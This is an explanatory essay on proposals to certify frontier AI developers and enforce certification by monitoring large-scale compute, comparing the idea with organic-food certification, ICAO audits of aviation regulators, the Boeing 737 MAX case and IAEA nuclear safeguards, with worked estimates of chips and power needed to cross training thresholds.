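# Third-party certification of AI developers, enforced by monitoring large-scale computing

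## What it means to certify an AI developer, and why computing power is watched

Certifying AI developers, the companies and other organisations that train AI models, is a proposed way to govern advanced AI. Independent bodies would check developers against a written safety standard and certify those that meet it. The proposal also involves tracking large collections of AI chips, the processors used to train and run models, so that a developer cannot easily do the regulated work without a certificate or in breach of its terms. Researchers call this tracking compute monitoring, where "compute" means computing power. Some parts of the scheme already exist in law, treaties and company practice, while others are still only proposals.

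### Standards, audits, certificates and licences

People use these words loosely, but the scheme is hard to understand without distinguishing between them. The American system for certifying organic food is a useful example because it has nearly all the same parts.

In organic farming, the standard is the set of federal regulations on how a farmer must grow something to sell it as organic. The audit is the inspection, when an outsider walks the fields and reads the farm's records, including records that the public never sees. A farm that passes gets a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not certify anyone, defines certification as "written assurance" from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, which gives the certificate some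 force after the inspection.

Accreditation means checking and approving the certifiers. According to its fact sheet *Certification* (2021), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) accredits state, private and foreign bodies as "certifying agents", and these agents certify the farms.

BSI, the British standards body, calls this field conformity assessment. Specialists in it also classify assessments by who carries them out. A farmer who inspects her own fields makes a first-party assessment, a supermarket that inspects its supplier makes a second-party one, and an outsider with no stake in the sale makes a third-party one. The outsider's independence is a matter of degree, because the farm usually pays its certifier. Accreditation exists partly to stop certifiers from passing a farm because it pays them.

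A licence is permission from the state to do something that is otherwise unlawful. An American farmer without an organic certificate may still grow and sell carrots; the law only stops her from calling them organic. If the law forbade her to sell carrots at all without the certificate, the certificate would be a licence. Certification of AI developers becomes much more like a licence once a government ties it to the right to use large numbers of chips, and much of the opposition is to this change. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) records the main objections to licensing large-scale AI computing, which are that it could keep out new competitors, concentrate power, and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator.

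### The scheme in four steps

A threshold determines who needs a certificate. Organic certification, for example, exempts sellers with sales under $5,000 a year. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Most current thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

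A certifier then examines each developer above the threshold. The next step is monitoring, which means searching for covered work done without a certificate or against its terms. In organic farming, monitoring relies on traceability records, unannounced inspections and complaints from the public. A USDA rule published in the Federal Register (2023) addressed both the records and the inspections.

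The last step is a sanction. USDA can impose a civil penalty or refer an operation for criminal investigation, though most cases end with the operation agreeing to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards*. In two cases listed in USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025*, a Texas producer agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop selling anything as organic without a certificate, and a Minnesota farm gave up its livestock certification until it corrects its earlier breaches.

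Proposals for AI differ mainly in where they put the monitoring. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposed starting with who owns the chips. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers, so a registry could list each chip's owner and record every sale. Anyone with many chips would then register a training run before starting it and describe its safety measures and tests. The data centre might file its own report as a cross-check. Possible sanctions included fines, criminal penalties, confiscating chips and halting a run midway. The essay argued that enforcement would have to work within weeks or months, because developers train and release models at that pace.

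The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, described a version that relies on compute providers, the companies that rent out large-scale computing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The provider would confirm that notice before giving the developer access to the chips, much as a bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account. Access could then depend on holding a certificate, and denying access would be part of the sanction. The board judged this technically feasible but did not address the politics.

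The provider model doesn't cover companies that train on their own chips, such as Meta, Google and Amazon, because no outside provider is involved to check those training runs. A registry of chip owners would cover them, which is a good reason to want both.

### Why a certificate is not enough

Certifiers examine only those who apply. An organic inspector visits the farms that applied for a certificate, and an AI certifier would likewise not examine a developer that never applied. A certified developer could also disclose one training run and hide another. The auditor relies on the developer's own staff, systems and list of runs. Good auditors will check that list against invoices and interviews, but a run on chips that a subsidiary rented abroad may leave no evidence at the developer's offices.

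Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used under half. A certifier with full access to all five would not have seen how the rest of the world's AI compute was used.

The organic trade has a similar problem when someone sells ordinary grain as organic. The fields look fine to an inspector, but the fraud shows up when a farm sells more organic grain than its certified land could grow. Compute monitoring is an attempt to do the same kind of check with chips, using records from whoever sold them, houses them or rents them out, rather than from the developer.

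### What a large training run looks like

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers inside it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on one of its model families, the company trained the largest version on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each server held eight chips, and each chip was rated at 700 watts, comparable to a small microwave oven. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them close together on very fast networks.

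Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs beyond roughly nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would do as well or better.

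### The case for computing as the point of control

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware, and the UN board's brief gives a condensed version. The argument starts from the claim that building frontier models requires large amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Chips have not improved nearly that fast, so most of the growth has come from developers buying more of them and running them for longer, which they would be unlikely to do if a cheaper method worked as well. However, some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute, and a better algorithm could reduce the amount every developer needs.

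Large-scale computing is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use satellite pictures and building permits to find AI data centres, looking for cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also noted what seems a more serious problem, that finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Most AI computing goes into running finished models for users, and a monitor has to tell that apart from training a new one.

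Computing power, unlike talent or ideas, has a limit that can be calculated. Chips are easy to count, and each has a known top speed. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and by the time available gives the most computation anyone could have done with them.

The owner of a chip can also refuse to let someone else use it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and a customer who is cut off loses the use of it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because a published method is easy to copy and stays available after its author withdraws it. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

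Finally, few firms supply the hardware. According to the UN board, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule binding those five companies would therefore cover most AI compute. But the biggest compute providers also develop AI or have close partnerships with developers, so under the scheme, some of them would have to report on their own business partners.

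The Asterisk essay considered whether a developer could evade monitoring by spreading a training run over many small or distant machines. It estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, this way would take about 10,000 laptops running for a month, or 600,000 for one night, if the method could be made to work. The essay judged the method too inefficient to undermine the case for monitoring, and expected ordinary intelligence work to detect an effort on that scale. That judgement, made in 2023 about frontier models, is less reassuring for runs that only just cross a fixed threshold, because those become easier every year.

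### How many chips a threshold implies

The size of such a run is easy to work out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each value). That is close enough to 10^15. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, and Meta's got 38% to 43% of their peak in the configurations that its paper reports, so 40% is a fair assumption. A day has 86,400 seconds. One chip therefore performs

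10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that.

The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its capacity equals about 1.475 million H100s, and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts. The table compares three sizes of training run with it, including the largest known run, which Epoch AI takes to be Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The power figures exclude cooling and follow the method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers and the network.

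| Training run | Chip-days | Chips for 100 days | Power for computing | Share of Colossus 2's chip capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 37 MW | 2% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 184 MW | 10% |

Colossus 2 could do about fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or finish one in roughly two days if its owner used the whole site for it. These figures probably overstate the hardware needed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would reduce the number of chips needed from 29,000 to about 14,500.

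With cooling, a site for 29,000 chips would draw perhaps 44 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives about 100 megawatts as the usual cut-off for its catalogue and notes that smaller sites are harder to find. A developer could shrink the site further by stretching the run to nine months, which would cut the requirement to some 10,700 chips. Satellite imagery is good for finding sites where a company could train the world's largest model, but it will miss many where someone could cross 10^26 FLOP, and it cannot distinguish one tenant's run from the other work inside a giant data centre. Monitoring therefore also requires records of chip sales and rentals, and ways of checking what the chips themselves have computed.

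Reporting thresholds also have to be low enough to reveal the training runs that matter. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is 100,000 chips. A developer with 29,000 chips could have completed a 10^26-operation run in 100 days without having to report its cluster. If it had also failed to report the model, the cluster reports would not have revealed the run. A threshold of 10^19 operations a second would have covered even the nine-month version, but would have meant watching many more facilities.

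## Aviation audits of states and the 2023 proposal to copy them for AI

In civil aviation, national authorities certify airlines, aircraft and pilots, much as USDA's agents certify farms. Unlike organic farming, aviation also has an international body that audits those authorities, and other countries can turn away planes from a country whose authority does its job badly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which such a country could lose trade in AI products and chips rather than landing rights.

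### Who certifies what in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Fifty-two governments negotiated its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in about a month in late 1944. ICAO writes standards for areas such as pilot training, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, but it doesn't license pilots or certify aircraft. Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its aviation authority issues the licences and certificates and inspects the people and companies that hold them. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

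ICAO audits national aviation authorities and not, directly, airlines or airports. This is close to accreditation, except that ICAO cannot take away a government's power to certify its own airlines, whereas USDA can stop a bad certifier from certifying farms.

### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO began its current audit programme in 1999. By the start of 2025 it had covered 187 member states, which between them oversee 99% of international air traffic. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each question that applies to the state as satisfactory or not, and a state that can't produce enough evidence fails the question. The score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is

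satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70%. Every question counts the same, so a gap in training records can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to flight safety.

The world average for the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The table breaks this average down by the eight parts of an oversight system that the audit questions cover.

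| What the state should do | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Issue detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Set up and fund an authority | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Employ qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Provide guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| License and certify | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Inspect licence and certificate holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
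| Resolve safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States improved much more at setting up an oversight system (the first five rows, which rose by an average of 9.6 points) than at running one (the last three, which rose by 3.7). The same could easily happen with AI regulation, since a government can pass a law far more quickly than it can train people to inspect AI developers.

A low score does not stop anyone from flying. For urgent cases ICAO has a separate finding, the "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting the holder of a licence or certificate use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk. ICAO's *Discussions on SSC and CAP* explains that an audit team can raise a concern provisionally, and ICAO then confirms or dismisses it. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state.

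The public sees less than governments do. Anyone can look up a state's latest score in each technical area in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*. States used to have more control over what was published. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described a system in which each government chose whether to post a one-page chart or its whole audit report, while officials in other countries could read the full confidential version.

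The scores are also a rough guide to safety. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), after ICAO sent a team to check its corrections. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that New Zealand scored 70.05% in a 2025 audit, lower than its previous result, though ICAO found no significant safety issues. Few people would conclude that flying is much safer in Nigeria than in New Zealand. A follow-up visit like Nigeria's checks whether the state has fixed earlier failings, so it tends to raise the score, while a new audit can find new failings. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024 and found that scores rose in 50 cases and fell in 39.

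Audits are infrequent too. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and other activities in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that pace ICAO would need nearly ten years to reach every member once, although it gives priority to states where it sees more risk. The head of the programme, Serkan Simitcioglu, said in July 2026 that ICAO needed to explore time limits on old results. Frontier developers release models every few months, so an AI regulator could pass an audit and a year later lack the expertise to oversee the newest models.

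It is hard to tell how much the audits have contributed to aviation's safety record. Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. But aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and ICAO credits technology as well as oversight. Annual figures are also noisy. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.

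### What happens to a state that fails

ICAO has no power to ban flights, so enforcement depends on other states. The FAA independently assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards and puts each country in one of two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a country with a failing grade, Category 2, may keep their existing services to the United States under closer surveillance, but may not add to them. Airlines from that country that don't yet fly to the United States may not start. Both groups can avoid the restrictions by hiring planes and crews from a properly supervised airline elsewhere.

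This sanction is fairly mild, but it can matter a good deal to a country that depends on American traffic. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026) reported that the FAA assessed the country again in August 2026.

The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. As of June 2026, its ban covered 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 were from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers inadequate, 22 were from Russia, and only six were banned for their own safety failings. A well-run airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its government's inspectors are poor, which gives it a reason to press its government for better ones.

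The European Commission argues that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the EU Air Safety List. The Commission is judging its own policy, and improvement can be slow. The EU removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list in June 2026, citing progress over the past 20 years (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026).

### Shipping and money laundering

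Trager and colleagues drew on two other bodies that audit states. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, leaves enforcement to ports, which can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of IMO standards. Ships from compliant countries can also face inspections and delays if they have called at ports in non-compliant ones, so a non-compliant country's trading partners have their own reasons to complain.

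The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up, deals with money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors use 11 expected outcomes to judge whether a country's laws work in practice, and it places weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how much good the added compliance did. An AI certifier would also struggle to measure its effect if its purpose were to prevent rare disasters, because years without one would be weak evidence that the rules were working.

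### The International AI Organization

In August 2023, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and eleven co-authors proposed that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify jurisdictions and leave the companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them.

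The 2023 proposal outlined one version of those standards, in which each state would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP suggested, and would have to describe the training data, method and hardware to the regulator in advance. The developer itself would also need a licence to train models with more than a certain amount of compute, and would have to show that its systems were secure. The third licence would be for data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 chips, which would have to account for every advanced chip they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

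Under the proposal, compute monitoring would support certification, and cloud companies and other data-centre operators would do much of the monitoring. The suggested thresholds are no longer consistent. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days on H100s, so a data centre with 900 H100s could finish it in about a month without needing a licence. The proposal expects regulators to adjust the model threshold over time, and suggests that it might be better to define data centres by total computing speed than by number of chips.

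National regulators would inspect companies, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. The IAIO would inspect companies itself only when a state asked, for instance because the state was too small to build its own agency. The main reason for this arrangement is secrecy. Checking a frontier model properly may require access to its internal workings and the methods used to build it, and a government with a leading AI industry would not want an international inspector to pass that knowledge to a rival. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had suggested in May 2023 that AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites itself. Trager and colleagues thought their version would protect secrets better and respond to breaches faster.

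To enforce the system, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The 2023 proposal argued that trade law would allow this, because it lets governments restrict trade to protect safety or essential security, provided the restrictions are not disguised protectionism.

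They also suggested making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally a treaty breach goes unpunished unless some government is willing to take on the burden of punishing it, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under this design, a state that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. They acknowledged that if one or two large markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

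In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a few major states might start the system by agreeing on minimum standards, and that the trade rules might then lead the rest to join.

### Why the proposal leaves out military AI

The proposal covers all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues gave three reasons for this exception. Private companies were building most of the leading systems, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments first developed. Governments were already discussing rules for those companies. Arms control is also slow and often fails, so tying civilian rules to it could delay them for years. They hoped civilian regulation would give states practice at monitoring that might later help with military systems.

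The Chicago Convention makes a similar exception for military aircraft. But a general-purpose model can write code for a bank or a weapons laboratory, whereas a fighter can't quickly be converted into an airliner. A government could also call a training run military to keep it away from the civilian regulator. The chips would look the same from outside, and the IAIO would have no right to enter and check. The exception probably made the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it leaves a large gap that any state could exploit.

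### Can anyone trace AI through a supply chain?

The 2023 proposal would have importing states require that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. This would be harder to enforce than a ban on an aeroplane, which has a registration mark and needs a runway that the state controls. A model is a file, and its contribution to a product may leave nothing to inspect. Suppose a factory in an uncertified country uses a local model to help design a brake part, and a carmaker in a certified country buys it. A customs officer could dismantle the part without learning which model helped design it.

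The 2023 proposal uses forestry as a model for tracing which products were made with certified AI. Certified and uncertified planks look alike, so the Forest Stewardship Council's system certifies each company that handles the wood. The equivalent for AI would be for every supplier to record which models it used and let an auditor check the records. That could work where a company pays for access to a model, because there will be a contract and invoices. It would work badly where an engineer has downloaded a free model and run it on the company's own machines. The proposal notes that developers can mark digital files to show where they came from, but a mark on a design file won't appear in a metal part made from it. It also acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control systems would have to develop further to handle it.

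The import ban looks more practical for AI sold directly as a service. A government can order cloud companies, app stores and large business customers to drop an uncertified provider, and check whether they have. The provider would lose much of its foreign revenue, which may be enough of a threat for a company that depends on exports. A ban on ordinary goods made with a little help from uncertified AI would be much more expensive to enforce, and I suspect few governments would try.

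Chips are much easier to trace than software. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, so the second of the two trade sanctions needs no new system of controls. But it does not affect chips a country already has, and it is less effective against a country that can make its own.

### Would large states accept being certified?

Trager and colleagues saw several reasons for governments to join. States with leading AI companies want access to foreign markets, and companies under strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. They also cited research on international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

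Mexico's experience fits this account, since a large country spent more than two years regaining its American rating. But Mexico needed access to the American market, and the United States could freeze the growth of Mexican airlines with little harm to itself. If the IAIO refused a certificate to the United States, by contrast, every other member would have to ban products made with American AI, including much of the software that its own companies use. Most would find a reason not to, and the IAIO's staff would know this when they wrote their assessment.

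Safety penalties have less effect on a large state that is already in conflict with the states enforcing them, as happened with Russia. The EU had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so putting Russian airlines on the safety list could restrict them little further.

According to the 2023 proposal, the major powers broadly share interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more, and some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' best systems. As one remedy, the proposal considers reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI. That would make those states more willing to join, but it would also give them influence over the body that judges them. A club of friendly countries would be quicker to set up and more willing to share information, but it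 would leave out some of the states whose AI most worries its members.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Under the proposal, the IAIO would trust national regulators to examine developers, and the regulators could in turn let a developer evaluate its own models. Aviation regulators also rely on manufacturers to check their own work, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement.

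Two of these aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled.

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing chose and paid the engineers who checked, on the FAA's behalf, that its designs met the agency's rules. On the MAX, their work included approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

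During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and made it work at low speeds too. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, but a House of Representatives committee found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, the manuals and training that airline pilots received did not mention the system.

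An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work. It did not object to delegation in itself. For AI, this suggests that a regulator can let developers run tests only if it has enough experts of its own to question the results and is told about changes made after the tests. Developers modify their models often, so the second condition may be harder to meet.

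China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that, on 13 March. Foreign regulators' power to refuse another country's aircraft was a useful check on the FAA, but they used it only after hundreds of people had died.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required new simulator training for pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work, forbids manufacturers to interfere with those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also limits what the FAA can delegate on new safety-critical features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.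 But Congress kept the delegation system, which the FAA could not have done without unless it had far more engineers.

ICAO later audited the FAA while American lawmakers were criticising the agency's oversight of Boeing, and found no significant safety concerns, as The Air Current reported. This doesn't show that the FAA was supervising Boeing well, because ICAO assesses a regulator's laws, staff and procedures, and a regulator can do well on all of these and still misjudge a particular aircraft. An IAIO audit could likewise miss a regulator's misjudgment of an AI model. To catch it, IAIO inspectors would have to examine the model themselves, which would give them the access to company secrets that Trager and colleagues designed the system to avoid.

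## Nuclear safeguards: inspection by counting material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest precedent for enforcing a rule by monitoring a physical input, and Altman and his colleagues had it in mind as a model for AI. It sends its own inspectors into countries' nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and agreed to let the IAEA check. These checks, called safeguards, consist mostly of counting uranium and plutonium.

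Nuclear safeguards count material because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Designing and assembling the rest is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them easy to track. The case for watching AI chips is similar, since they too are scarce, detectable and hard to do without.

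### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state starts by declaring its facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and by describing their layout. The operators keep accounts of their material, and the state passes these to the IAEA. For each area of a facility, the sum is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

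In a store of fuel rods, the difference between the amount of material recorded and the amount found should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it rarely is, because no measurement is exact. If a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 10 kg could go missing and be mistaken for measurement error.

Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They put tamper-evident seals on stored material and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the recordings show no tampering, the last count still holds.

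Inspectors can't measure everything closely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and a thief wants 8 kg. If he empties eight cans, an inspector has to check about 250 to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but a quick weighing of each is enough. If he takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, the inspector needs to check fewer than 30, but with much better instruments. IAEA inspectors therefore make rough checks of many containers and precise checks of a few. According to Baker, they aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

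If the figures don't add up, the IAEA asks the state to explain and may repeat its measurements. Serious cases go to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can do this without proof that the state diverted material, as long as the IAEA can't verify that none was diverted. Baker notes, however, that in practice the IAEA seems to reserve reporting for cases with fairly clear evidence. The IAEA can withdraw technical help and suspend a state's membership privileges, but only other governments can impose severe sanctions.

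Nuclear safeguards are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

### Significant quantities and detection time

The IAEA defines its inspection goal as an amount of material and a deadline for detection, because inspectors cannot measure whether a state is going to build a bomb. The amount, called the "significant quantity", is roughly how much material someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive from, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline, called the detection time, depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

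| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

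Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. One significant quantity is about 1,670 kg of uranium at 4.5% enrichment, a typical level for reactor fuel, and about 42 kg at 60%. Inspectors at a given facility therefore know how much missing material would matter and how soon they have to detect the loss.

Both figures have critics. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, or 5 to 16 kg of high enriched uranium, depending on the builder's skill. The deadlines also look generous, since a monthly check could come weeks after someone had turned stolen metal into components. However, the conversion times assume that the state has everything else ready, and they leave out transport and final assembly.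 Even a target that is somewhat too lax allows the IAEA to plan inspections and lets outsiders see when the agency misses it.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors under the original system checked the facilities that a state had declared, which left a much larger gap than the system's choice of numbers did. Iraq had not declared the facilities that mattered. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where the IAEA had been routinely checking declared fuel in other buildings.

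Baker writes that Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the system. The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that states can add to the first. It requires them to report many things besides nuclear material, including uranium mines, research, other buildings on nuclear sites, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and exports of specified equipment. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and the other parties, for instance, requires the identity, quantity and intended location of each item exported. Because a secret plant needs supplies, these reports give inspectors more chances to notice inconsistencies.

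The protocol also lets inspectors visit almost any location in the country, with some qualifications. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material, which are hard to clean away completely. But the IAEA relies heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look. The IAEA is still useful to an agency that already knows about a secret plant, because other governments are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's spies.

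States can decline the protocol, and assessing those that accept it takes time. By 2024 it was in force alongside a full safeguards agreement in 137 states. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a repost of an IAEA article, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

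### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA later concluded that three undeclared locations there had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025, its Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law.

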